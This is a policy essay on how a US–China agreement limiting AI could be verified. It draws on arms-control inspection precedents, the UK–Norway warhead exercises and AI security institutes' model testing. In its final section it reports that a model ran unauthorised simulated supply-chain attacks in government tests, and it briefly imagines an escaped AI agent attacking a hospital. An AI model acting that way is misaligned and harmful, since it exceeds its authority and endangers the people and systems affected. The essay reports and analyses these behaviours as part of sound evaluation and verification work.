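Past arms-control agreements provide a long record of how states have divided up this work. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has catalogued agreements since 1817 and coded the content of each in detail. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* dates the first version of the database to June 2024 and a larger one to a year later. Uppsala University puts the total at 128 agreements up to 2021. In April 2026 the centre invited about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and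 students to spend two days applying the data to AI.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms (specific arrangements for checking compliance) from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The inspectors were either the parties themselves, a new body created by the treaty, or an existing organisation. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and a new or existing body did the inspecting in 4.9%. In treaties with more members, such bodies accounted for 47.4% of mechanisms.

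These figures are shares of mechanisms, not of treaties. *Who Watches?*, a companion study of the same 99 mechanisms by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, gives the raw count for the bilateral mechanisms as 58 out of 61. It attributes the 99 to 31 agreements, two fewer than the other team counted. The multilateral figures below follow from its percentages.

| Who inspects | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
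|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| A body that the treaty created, or an existing outside body | 3 | 18 |
| Total mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

As the left-hand column shows, two states that sign an arms agreement almost always verify it themselves. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a group of middle powers can act as an intermediary between Washington and Beijing.

But the figures are weaker evidence of why states inspect each other, and they don't measure whether doing so works better. A single treaty can contribute many mechanisms, so the 61 cases are not 61 independent decisions. The detailed American–Soviet missile treaties probably weigh heavily, and the 95% may partly reflect the habits of one pair of governments. The database also includes only agreements that states concluded. It omits outside inspectorates that two rivals discussed and dropped, as the United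 States and Russia did with the Trilateral Initiative, and deals that failed because neither side would admit the other's inspectors. The causes could also run in both directions, since two states may choose a bilateral treaty because they can inspect each other.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their checks were. They gave the most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access, then to whether inspections happened automatically and how much of a weapon's life the checks covered. The American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties scored highest, with START I at 58.69, New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference more to politics than to the danger of the weapons. In their view, two roughly equal powers had the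 same incentive and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which relied on IAEA inspectors, has the next highest score, 48.82. An outside body can evidently obtain inspection terms almost as demanding as those two superpowers grant each other, at least when the inspected country badly wants relief from sanctions. The scores depend on weights the team chose, and they measure what a treaty provides on paper. A treaty can score well and still collapse, as the Iran deal did after the United States left in 2018.

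Chennery and colleagues also found that states inspecting each other tend to get close access to particular items, such as a missile or a launcher, while institutions more often get access to whole areas. Counting a rival's chips would fit the first pattern. The finding matters for Whole-Lab Inspection because letting a rival's officials roam through a laboratory and its message archive would give them the kind of access that states have more often given to institutions. Institutions also carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, so states seem to prefer that an institution do the inspecting when suspicion is high.

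Andersson Sundén and colleagues themselves argue for a new inspectorate, though for a different kind of agreement. They say an AI treaty with many members would need its own, partly because an independent secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They set aside the question of whether the United States and China would sign anything.

### When states hand the job to somebody else

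Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, offers an explanation for these patterns based on who is hurt when a country breaks an agreement, whether the victims' own government wants to protect them, and whether the victims can easily tell what happened and who did it.

The World Trade Organization needs no inspectors because a steel exporter shut out by an illegal tariff knows at once and complains to its government, which brings the case. Victims of human rights abuses also know they have been harmed, but their own government is usually the offender, so campaign groups carry the complaint abroad. In arms control, the victims are other states, which want to protect themselves but may feel no effect from a secret weapons programme until it is too late. Dai concludes that these states must either monitor each other or pay a treaty body to do it, and that the treaty body becomes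 more attractive as membership grows, because it is cheaper.

Two countries that inspect each other need two arrangements, one in each direction. If ten countries that host large numbers of AI chips all inspected one another, they would need 90 (10 × 9), and each would have to admit nine foreign teams. A common agency would need ten. Dai also notes that a few wealthy states with a strong interest may pay for monitoring that benefits everyone, which the United States and China could plainly afford to do.

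An AI limit would be hard to classify because violations differ in how visible they are. A secret training run resembles a secret weapons programme, since nobody abroad feels its effects. A cyberattack by an escaped agent is more like a tariff, because a victim such as a hospital or health portal knows that something has gone wrong, though perhaps not who caused it. When a company's system harms people in its own country, the government may prefer to keep quiet. Two-way inspection suits secret training runs best. For incidents, victims would be a ready source of evidence, and the two powers would mostly need a rule about when to share it.

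Dai's theory deals with multilateral agreements, so it doesn't show which option two governments should choose. It also assumes that the states want to know the truth, but in the 1980s one of them did not want the agreement at all.

### The six-nation offer on nuclear tests

The closest precedent for a middle-power verifier between two superpowers is an offer that one of the superpowers turned down. In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania jointly appealed to the nuclear powers to halt the arms race. In October 1985, a few weeks before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva, the six countries' leaders wrote to both men, asking them to suspend nuclear tests for twelve months and offering to help verify that the tests had stopped.

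The offer was technically serious. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record large explosions. Sweden had run an observatory for this purpose at Hagfors since the 1960s, and India had a seismic array at Gauribidanur. Small explosions are harder to detect from far away. In August 1986, at a meeting in Ixtapa, Mexico, the six improved the offer by proposing temporary stations at the test sites, in co-operation with both governments.

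Gorbachev had already unilaterally stopped Soviet testing on 6 August 1985. He welcomed the offer and said in January 1986 that he was ready to use the six countries' help, including on site. This was an easy concession, because he wanted to press the Americans to stop as well. It was still notable, since earlier Soviet leaders had spent decades denouncing foreign inspection as espionage.

Reagan declined. His administration held that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, and that the Soviet Union had probably broken the existing 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. In March 1986 he instead invited Soviet experts to Nevada to examine CORRTEX, an American method of measuring an explosion from a cable buried beside it. If they were satisfied, he wanted the two countries to use it to check the existing limit, with American instruments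 in Soviet ground rather than Swedish or Indian ones.

Something similar had happened in 1962, when eight non-aligned countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, proposed that an international commission of scientists monitor a ban on nuclear testing. The Soviet Union accepted the text as a basis for talks. The United States objected that it did not clearly oblige a suspected country to let the commission in. In 1963 the two powers and Britain agreed to ban all but underground tests, a ban they could monitor without entering each other's territory.

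Neither episode shows that a superpower will always reject middle-power inspectors. In 1986 the Reagan administration opposed the test ban itself, and no choice of inspector, including the six countries, would have changed that. Middle powers that offered to verify an AI cap today would also risk finding that one side did not want a cap. The government that was further behind in AI might be more receptive to their offer.

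### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

While the governments argued, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, led the American side, and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy who advised Gorbachev, led the Soviet one. Six weeks later, seismologists from American universities installed the first instruments at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site. Two more stations followed nearby, along with matching ones around the Nevada site.

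The scientists had no authority to verify anything, and the American government had not asked them to, but they could gather data that nobody in the West had. The rock under eastern Kazakhstan carried vibrations very well, better than the rock under Nevada, so instruments close to the site could detect quite small explosions. This finding also supported seismologists who thought that Washington had been overestimating the size of Soviet tests and so had weak grounds for accusing the Soviets of cheating.

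The project also depended on the host's goodwill. The United States kept testing during the Soviet moratorium, and in February 1987 the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. The Soviet authorities then required the Americans to switch off their instruments during each test. The stations could help verify a halt in testing, because a recording with no signal is good evidence that no test took place, but they could not measure tests when the host government did not allow it.

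Soon afterwards the two governments checked each other's tests directly. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed verification rules for two testing treaties they had signed in the 1970s, and ratified both treaties.

The private scientists had helped make such visits thinkable. In Dai's terms, they filled a gap left by a state that had no interest in the information. An American university group that exchanged testing methods with Chinese researchers could do something similar for AI, and would need less from either government than a bloc of middle powers would. But it would probably also be refused access to anything secret.

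### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, and no third party took part in the checking.

Inspectors first confirmed each side's declared stock, then watched its destruction. After that, each side could make a fixed number of short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and fewer later. An inspection team named the site it wanted to see only after landing in the country, and the hosts then had nine hours to get the team there.

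Each side also kept a continuous watch on one plant in the other's country. Up to thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors did the same outside a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The Americans therefore checked vehicles large enough to carry the banned missile and used an X-ray machine to look inside some canisters. In March 1990 the Soviet side sent several missiles out of the gate without letting the Americans scan them. After protests and argument, the two governments agreed on how the inspectors could use the machine, and the inspections continued.

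The INF arrangements are strong evidence that rivals can inspect each other's most sensitive industry for years without an intermediary, but they had advantages that an AI limit would lack. The treaty banned a class of missile, so finding a single one would have proved a breach, while an AI cap would allow training up to a threshold. A missile is also several metres long and cannot be sent over a network, as an AI model can. Finally, the inspectors at Votkinsk worked at the factory gate and never saw the design office, whereas Whole-Lab Inspection would open the equivalent part of an AI lab.

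The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. When the United States later concluded that Russia had built a banned missile, it relied on its own intelligence, because neither side still had the right to send inspectors. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and outsiders had to decide which government to believe.

### Secrets, other countries and broken relations

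States are most reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, largely because it saw inspections as a cover for spying. The talks on a complete ban failed partly over that gap. An outside verifier would ease that fear only if it could keep what it saw confidential, and inspectors from a middle power such as Norway can also leak information or take bribes.

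The two powers do not own all the chips. MIRI estimates in its draft that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two paused together without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. American and Chinese inspectors would therefore also need to visit data centres in other countries, and might have to pressure reluctant governments to let them in. The agreement would then fall into the multilateral category, in which outside bodies do nearly half of the inspecting.

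Inspections that rivals carry out on each other also stop when the two fall out, often over something unrelated. Under New START, the last American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its own inspectors from travelling. It suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

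The record between the United States and China is no better. China cut off several military channels and suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan. An inspection agreement between the two countries would have to remain in force through further arms sales.

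An outside inspectorate could also lose access, as the IAEA did in Iran in 2025. But Beijing would gain less by expelling Singaporean inspectors than by expelling American ones in retaliation for a US action. Each side's leverage over the other helps keep access open while both want the agreement, but it also gives either side a quick way to end the agreement when angry.

Governments can combine mutual inspection with checks by other countries. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, created a joint agency in 1991 in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well. Under a similar arrangement for AI, American and Chinese inspectors could examine each other's laboratories, while an agency staffed by other countries checked data centres in the rest of the world and kept its own cameras on the chips at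 declared American and Chinese sites. Those cameras might keep running even if the two powers expelled each other's inspectors.

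## Checking without learning secrets: the UK–Norway warhead exercises

Washington and Beijing would leave an outside agency's cameras running only if they were sure the agency learned nothing beyond what the agreement allowed. Inspecting nuclear warheads raises the same problem. Warhead designs are closely guarded secrets, and most countries have promised not to seek them, so an inspector from one of those countries has to confirm that a warhead is gone without learning how it worked. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, began studying how to do this. Their programme, the UK–Norway Initiative, is probably the best available test of whether a state without a technology can verify a state that has it.

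### Why Norway took part

By the NPT's 2005 review conference, many governments suspected that the weapon states had lost interest in the disarmament they had promised. Britain, which had been studying verification since 1998, offered there to work on it with a country that had no nuclear weapons. Norwegian experts then reviewed the British studies. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), they thought Britain had started from the technology it already had instead of asking what inspectors needed to know. They also urged that countries without nuclear weapons help design the measuring equipment from early on.

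In early 2007 four Norwegian laboratories specialising in nuclear energy, defence, radiation protection and seismology met Britain's defence ministry and its Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the country's warheads. VERTIC, the London non-profit that published the study by Cliff and colleagues, joined as an independent observer. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the Norwegian scientists wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could make other countries more confident that a weapon state was disarming. The two governments believed no weapon state had worked on this with a non-weapon state before.

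The NPT limited what the UK and Norway could share. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids those states to seek or receive that help. If a British official had shown a Norwegian inspector the inside of a warhead, both governments could have broken the treaty. The Norwegian inspectors therefore had to avoid learning too much.

### The 2009 exercise in Norway

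To stay within the treaty, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a weapon state that had promised to dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors. The Norwegian hosts knew no British secrets, so they could not reveal any. The teams used a real Norwegian nuclear site, set up to represent a weapons laboratory. They used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that cannot fuel a nuclear bomb, in place of plutonium.

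The British inspectors first visited in December 2008 to tour the site and negotiate what they could do there. They asked to measure the bomb before it went into its container, to be sure the reading came from the bomb itself. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape. The two teams had begun to behave like rivals, even though they were friendly scientists and the exercise was set in an invented country.

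The main exercise followed in June 2009 and took several days. Its central steps were these:

1. The inspectors handed over their phones and watches. The hosts checked their identities, searched them with a metal detector and escorted them into the secure area, where covers hid sensitive equipment and markings showed where they could not go.
2. The inspectors had the empty dismantling area swept with radiation detectors, to make sure that nobody had hidden nuclear material there in advance. Norwegian staff then fixed seals inside it under their supervision.
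3. The bomb arrived in a closed container. An information barrier measured the radiation coming through the container and showed a green light, meaning that the contents matched Torland's declaration.
4. Norwegian staff took the bomb apart out of sight while the inspectors checked the people, equipment and containers that went in or out.
5. When the containers came out, the inspectors used the information barrier on the one that supposedly held the bomb's nuclear core, and ordinary detectors on the others to confirm that they were empty.
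6. They sealed the container with the core, kept track of it through the later stages and followed it into a monitored store.

The controls in the first step are examples of managed access, in which a host lets outsiders into a secret place under agreed rules. The hosts also supplied and operated the equipment in the secure area and read the inspectors' notes before letting them out. The remaining steps create a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where an object has been. If no radioactive material left by another route, the core in the store must have come from the object that arrived at the start.

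Because the hosts supplied the seals, they could have replaced a broken one with an identical copy. The inspectors therefore added a dab of glitter glue to each seal and photographed the pattern, which nobody could reproduce. Later, in their own room, they used their own software to flick between old and new photographs and see whether anything had moved.

Some of the practical problems were mundane. Seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. An employee who didn't know about the exercise pulled on a sealed door, and only the simulated camera footage showed that it was an accident. The hosts also ran short of escorts, so inspectors were sometimes alone with the containers and could take measurements unsupervised.

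The inspectors ended with high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were equally confident that they had given away no secrets. That is a good result for managed access with a cooperative host, but weaker evidence about a dishonest one because, as Cliff and colleagues note, nobody in the exercises played a cheat.

### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the two countries held a harder exercise at an AWE site in Britain, in a low-security building unconnected with real dismantling. Britain now played the weapon state, and the Norwegian inspectors included people who had worked for the OPCW. The planners told the British hosts to put security first, act as if they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests without volunteering help. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) describes what followed.

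The British hosts refused to supply maps or building plans and banned satellite positioning devices. They would not explain how the bomb's container was built, so the Norwegians could not judge whether someone might tamper with it without breaking the seal. At most four inspectors could enter at a time, for 75 minutes. The hosts cited explosives and radiation safety, which was part of the reason, but a small group on a short visit was also easier to control. The teams had not agreed on what "the facility" meant. The Norwegians thought it was the room with the container, while the British counted the whole building, so the inspectors lost much of their time changing into protective clothing.

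One method for dealing with equipment supplied by the host worked fairly well. The Norwegians picked two sets of seals at random from the hosts' stock and took one set away to pull apart in a laboratory. If the hosts had doctored the stock, they could not have known which seals the laboratory would examine. The other set went into a clear bag that both teams meant to keep in view until the hosts applied the seals, though both lost sight of it at some points.

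The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results, and could not tell how someone might have smuggled material out. The two governments were as friendly as they had been in 2009, and the main change was the instruction to the hosts. This makes the British exercise the better guide to what a Norwegian team might face in an American or Chinese AI laboratory. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, concludes that ad hoc visits are unlikely to be very useful and that both sides should settle definitions and procedures in detail beforehand. AI inspectors would also need detailed agreement in advance on terms such as "training run" and "data centre".

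### How the information barrier worked

Plutonium and cobalt-60 both give off gamma rays with characteristic energies. The information barrier had a germanium detector to measure these energies and an electronic unit that compared them with those of the declared material. It showed a green light for a match and a red one for no match or too little material, then deleted the measurements. Britain and Norway each built a prototype from a joint design. The inspectors used the device four times in 2009, and it showed green each time.

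That version could recognise only cobalt. The later one measured plutonium and checked whether it was the kind used in weapons, which is mostly plutonium-239 with little plutonium-240. Suppose the two sides set a minimum of nine parts plutonium-239 to one part plutonium-240. Material at 15 to 1 or 30 to 1 turns the light green, while plutonium from a power station, at perhaps 2.5 to 1, turns it red. The inspector never learns the exact ratio, which the host may regard as secret. But an inspector who could change the threshold and repeat the test would soon work it out, so both sides must fix the threshold in advance and make sure nobody can alter it.

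In autumn 2012 the team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. The team then improved the analysis and checked it in 2014 against internationally recognised samples.

The electronics were less of a problem than getting both sides to trust them. According to *Information barriers and authentication*, such a device must release no classified information, and it must convince the inspector that the display accurately reflects what is in the container. A host that built the device could add a hidden switch that turned the light green on command, while an inspector who built it could add a memory that kept the measurements. Letting each side examine it in turn doesn't solve this, because whoever has it last could alter it.

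Joint design reduced this problem, since both countries knew what each part should do. They kept the device simple and used standard commercial components. The host could swap modules when the inspectors asked, so they could take the originals away for checking. Even after a measurement, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data. The team also wrote the software twice, in a high-level programming language and in a low-level one closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out which was easier to check.

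Random choice also helps, as it did with the seals. Suppose the host supplies ten devices, and the inspectors pick five at random to take apart and one of the rest to use. If the inspectors can recognise a rigged device when they open it, a host that rigged one would have a 50% chance of being caught and only a 10% chance of seeing it used. Rigging more devices would make the host likelier to be caught and less likely to get a rigged device into use undetected.

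Even so, by 2015 the two governments still described the barrier as a research tool and said several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection.

### Proving that the first object was a warhead

The 2009 inspectors could follow the object from the door to the store, but they could not prove that it was an Odin bomb when it arrived. Norway and Britain call this the initialization problem. A cheating host might remove some of the nuclear material from a warhead beforehand, or keep the real weapon and present a dummy that gave off the right radiation. The information barrier showed only that the declared material was present, and the hosts could have forged the serial numbers and documents they provided.

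More detailed measurements would make it harder to build a dummy warhead that would pass inspection. For example, the team planned to check whether the amount of plutonium was above a threshold. But each added measurement reveals more about the warhead's design, which makes this a severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security. In 2010 Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help maintain the chain of custody, but that its role in the initialization problem was unclear.

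At a workshop in London in December 2011, delegates from twelve countries without nuclear weapons and from the United States suggested that inspectors follow a weapon through more of its life. An inspector who had watched a warhead leave a missile would have more reason to believe it was real than one who first saw a closed box at a dismantling plant.

### The four-nation partnership and the IPNDV

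The United States and Sweden joined Britain and Norway's collaboration in 2015, according to a timeline by the British official Chambers (2020). FIIA's *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019) lists the four-country group as the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Sweden's membership is interesting for a plan that relies on middle powers, because Sweden did not join NATO until 2024 and so worked on American and British verification from outside the alliance.

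The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) also dates from 2015 but is much larger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes it as a coalition of 25 countries led by the Initiative, an American non-profit, and the US State Department. Its members ran a hands-on dismantlement exercise called NuDiVe in 2019 and again in 2022.

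These programmes have trained people and tested procedures, but no foreign inspector has yet verified the dismantling of a real warhead under a treaty. They are a good model for work that middle powers could do on AI before any agreement exists. The British participants found that the Norwegians challenged their long-held opinions. Both teams thought other governments would not trust a verification system unless states without nuclear weapons had helped create it.

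### Matching the parts to AI

A similar inspection of an AI developer would match the exercises roughly as follows.

| In the warhead exercises | In checking an AI limit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead | The model's weights | A developer can copy them |
| The information barrier | A secure computer that examines secret data and reports only whether it complies | Both sides must trust the computer |
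| The item that the host declares | The training run that the developer declares | There may be a larger run elsewhere |
| Seals and chain of custody | Digital fingerprints of the model at each stage of training | They show nothing about files that nobody fingerprinted |
| Checks at the door | Monitoring of data links and visitors | Much of the traffic is legitimate and secret |

The digital fingerprints, called hashes, are short numbers that a computer calculates from files. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. A developer could give an inspector a hash of its model after, say, every thousand steps of training. The inspector would later choose one interval at random. The secure computer would load the saved model from the start of that interval, repeat the thousand steps with the declared code and data, and show green if the resulting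 model's hash matched the declared one. Amodo lists the use of agreed training code and data among the claims that inspectors might want to check.

The test is difficult because AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, and even a tiny difference changes the hash. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites work that got identical results on several types of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of the calculations.

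AI inspectors would have one advantage over the British team in Norway, because they could be present from the start of a new model's training, whereas Britain's warheads existed long before the initiative. A new model starts as random numbers, so inspectors could record its full history from the first step, as the London workshop suggested for weapons. But models trained before an agreement would raise the initialization problem again, since a company could present last year's model as its best and hide a stronger one.

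### Building a computer both sides can trust

The secure computer could sit in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Baker and colleagues want small clusters of chips that both sides can guard, which they say still need to be built.

The chips themselves would be hard to verify. Scher and Thiergart point out that both governments would need to know that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, Intel or the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, had planted a weakness. Chips with openly published designs exist, but they are far slower than the best AI hardware. Agreeing on a computer might take years of joint work, although several layers of ordinary security around chips that neither side fully trusted could be enough. The UK–Norway barrier was far simpler than an AI server and was still a research tool after eight years.

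*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes instead adding a device to AI chips, inside a casing meant to resist tampering even by a determined state. The device would act as a "trusted third party" between governments, checking that each side kept the rules without revealing either side's work. In effect, every chip would carry an information barrier. If the device worked, it would do much of what a middle-power inspector might offer, though someone would still have to make and check the devices.

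*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor a data centre without a processor that both rivals trust. A gateway would record traffic between the data centre's computers and the outside world for later checking, much as the British inspectors watched the doors while the Norwegians worked inside.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft whose author invites corrections, develops a related idea in more detail. Glass splitters copy the traffic on the cables leaving a group of servers. A simple device, trusted by the inspecting country, turns this traffic into hashes and sends out only those. The operator keeps the original data. It also receives a copy of the device's output and recalculates the hashes, so it can confirm that no secrets have left.

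Later the inspecting country picks some hashes at random, and the operator must load the matching data into a sealed computing area inside its own data centre. Each side then uses its own computer there to repeat the work and check it against the rules. A result leaves the area only if the two computers agree. The only parts the two countries need to inspect together are simple optical ones that do no computing, such as splitters made from fused glass strands.

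The draft says that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices, which fits the British and Norwegian experience. The draft's own design is ambitious and still exists only on paper. It is meant to be installed in weeks or months and to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. It could also leak a little information. The inspecting side's computer could deliberately give a wrong answer, and whether a result came out would then reveal one bit, a single yes or no. At one bit a day, extracting a model of 8 trillion bits would take about 22 billion years. But a single bit could answer a well-chosen question, such as whether the data came from a military project, so the two sides would need to limit how many faults they tolerate.

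An honest fault would at first look the same as cheating. The cause could be as innocent as the employee who pulled on the sealed door in Norway, and the draft doesn't say how the two governments would tell an accident from cheating. A middle power such as Singapore or the Netherlands might help by running a third computer on the same data, which would show which of the other two gave the odd result, as long as both the US and China trusted it. The draft also suggests using guards from varied backgrounds to prevent tampering, and many countries could provide them.

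### Where the comparison is weak

Britain and Norway were NATO allies. A leaked British secret would have embarrassed both governments and might have broken the NPT, but it would not have reached an enemy through Norway unless Norway leaked it in turn. Under a US–China AI agreement, each government would worry that an inspector might pass its secrets to the other. The exercises also did not enforce a real treaty, so neither team had a military reason to cheat or an incentive to make false accusations. Confidence dropped in 2010 when the planners only asked the hosts to be less helpful, which suggests that a real dispute might damage it much more.

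Model weights are also harder to detect than plutonium. Plutonium gives off radiation that the host cannot switch off, and the inspectors could detect it at the door unless it was shielded. Weights give off nothing, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, would fit on a drive smaller than a matchbox. Taking away visitors' phones and using the gateway would help, but inspectors would have to watch the operator's staff as closely as the operator watched them.

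Scale is another difficulty. The 2009 team followed one object for several days, while the working draft expects an automated system to screen millions of AI tasks a day, even if it samples only a small fraction of them.

Finally, Norway had a legal duty not to learn how warheads work and no weapons programme that could use the knowledge. No treaty forbids Canada from learning how OpenAI trains its models, and Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, might want what Canadian inspectors learned. An AI agreement could create a similar duty, for example by barring inspectors from working for AI developers for some years after their inspections. The inspectors' own government would have to enforce it, but might also want its companies to catch up.

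## Testing expertise and pooled compute: what a bloc could supply

Confidentiality rules for Canadian or Norwegian inspectors matter only if those countries have people who understand what they are inspecting and computers to check a developer's claims. Middle powers have more of both than their distance from the AI frontier suggests, but they have so far practiced almost entirely on models that developers chose to show them or had already released.

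### What the AI security institutes can do

Several governments have institutes that evaluate advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is probably the strongest among middle powers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The two institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model before release in late 2024, under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI added those three companies to its partners in May 2026.

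Much of UK AISI's published work measures how well models can hack. Its short tests each require a model to solve a single puzzle, such as exploiting a flaw in one program. Its long tests, called cyber ranges, require the model to break into a simulated company network step by step. In spring 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The model succeeded 71.4% of the time at the hardest level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It also became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks.

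The institute tests how models behave as well as what they can do. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

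In July 2026 UK AISI published its first comparison between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Each had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with little security training, while the eight hardest usually require a specialist with ten years' experience.

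On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The institute also ran each model ten times through a 32-step attack on a simulated network, an attack it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an Anthropic model released almost seven months before it. UK AISI concluded from these results that the two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested in 2025.

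That summary overstates V4-Pro's ability. On the simulated network, it did worse than a seven-month-old Anthropic model that had not been the best at hacking even when it was new. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, and says that neither should be used to infer other abilities. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, finishing about three weeks after the model's release, and found its hacking ability comparable to that of one of the same American models. The two institutes work closely together, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they worked separately.

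Japan's institute has shown how easily such a test can go wrong. In October 2026 it published a test of how well GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, could write attack code for 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the model at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below its predecessor's 2.80. The team read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks.

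The team changed three settings in the software connecting the model to the test, which among other things let the model see its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2 reached only 3.37 with the same changes. Z.ai reported about 8.70 for GLM-5.3, and CAISI, which counted the best of three tries, got about 9.8. A verifier enforcing a ban on releasing models that can write such attacks might have cleared GLM-5.3 on the first result, even though nobody was trying to fool the testers.

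### The international network

Ten governments have linked their testing bodies in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China (NAAIMES, 2026). They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

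The members have practised testing together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant. Another joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. The network finished its first guide to good practice when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to make results comparable and how to draw out a model's full ability, which the Japanese test at first failed to do.

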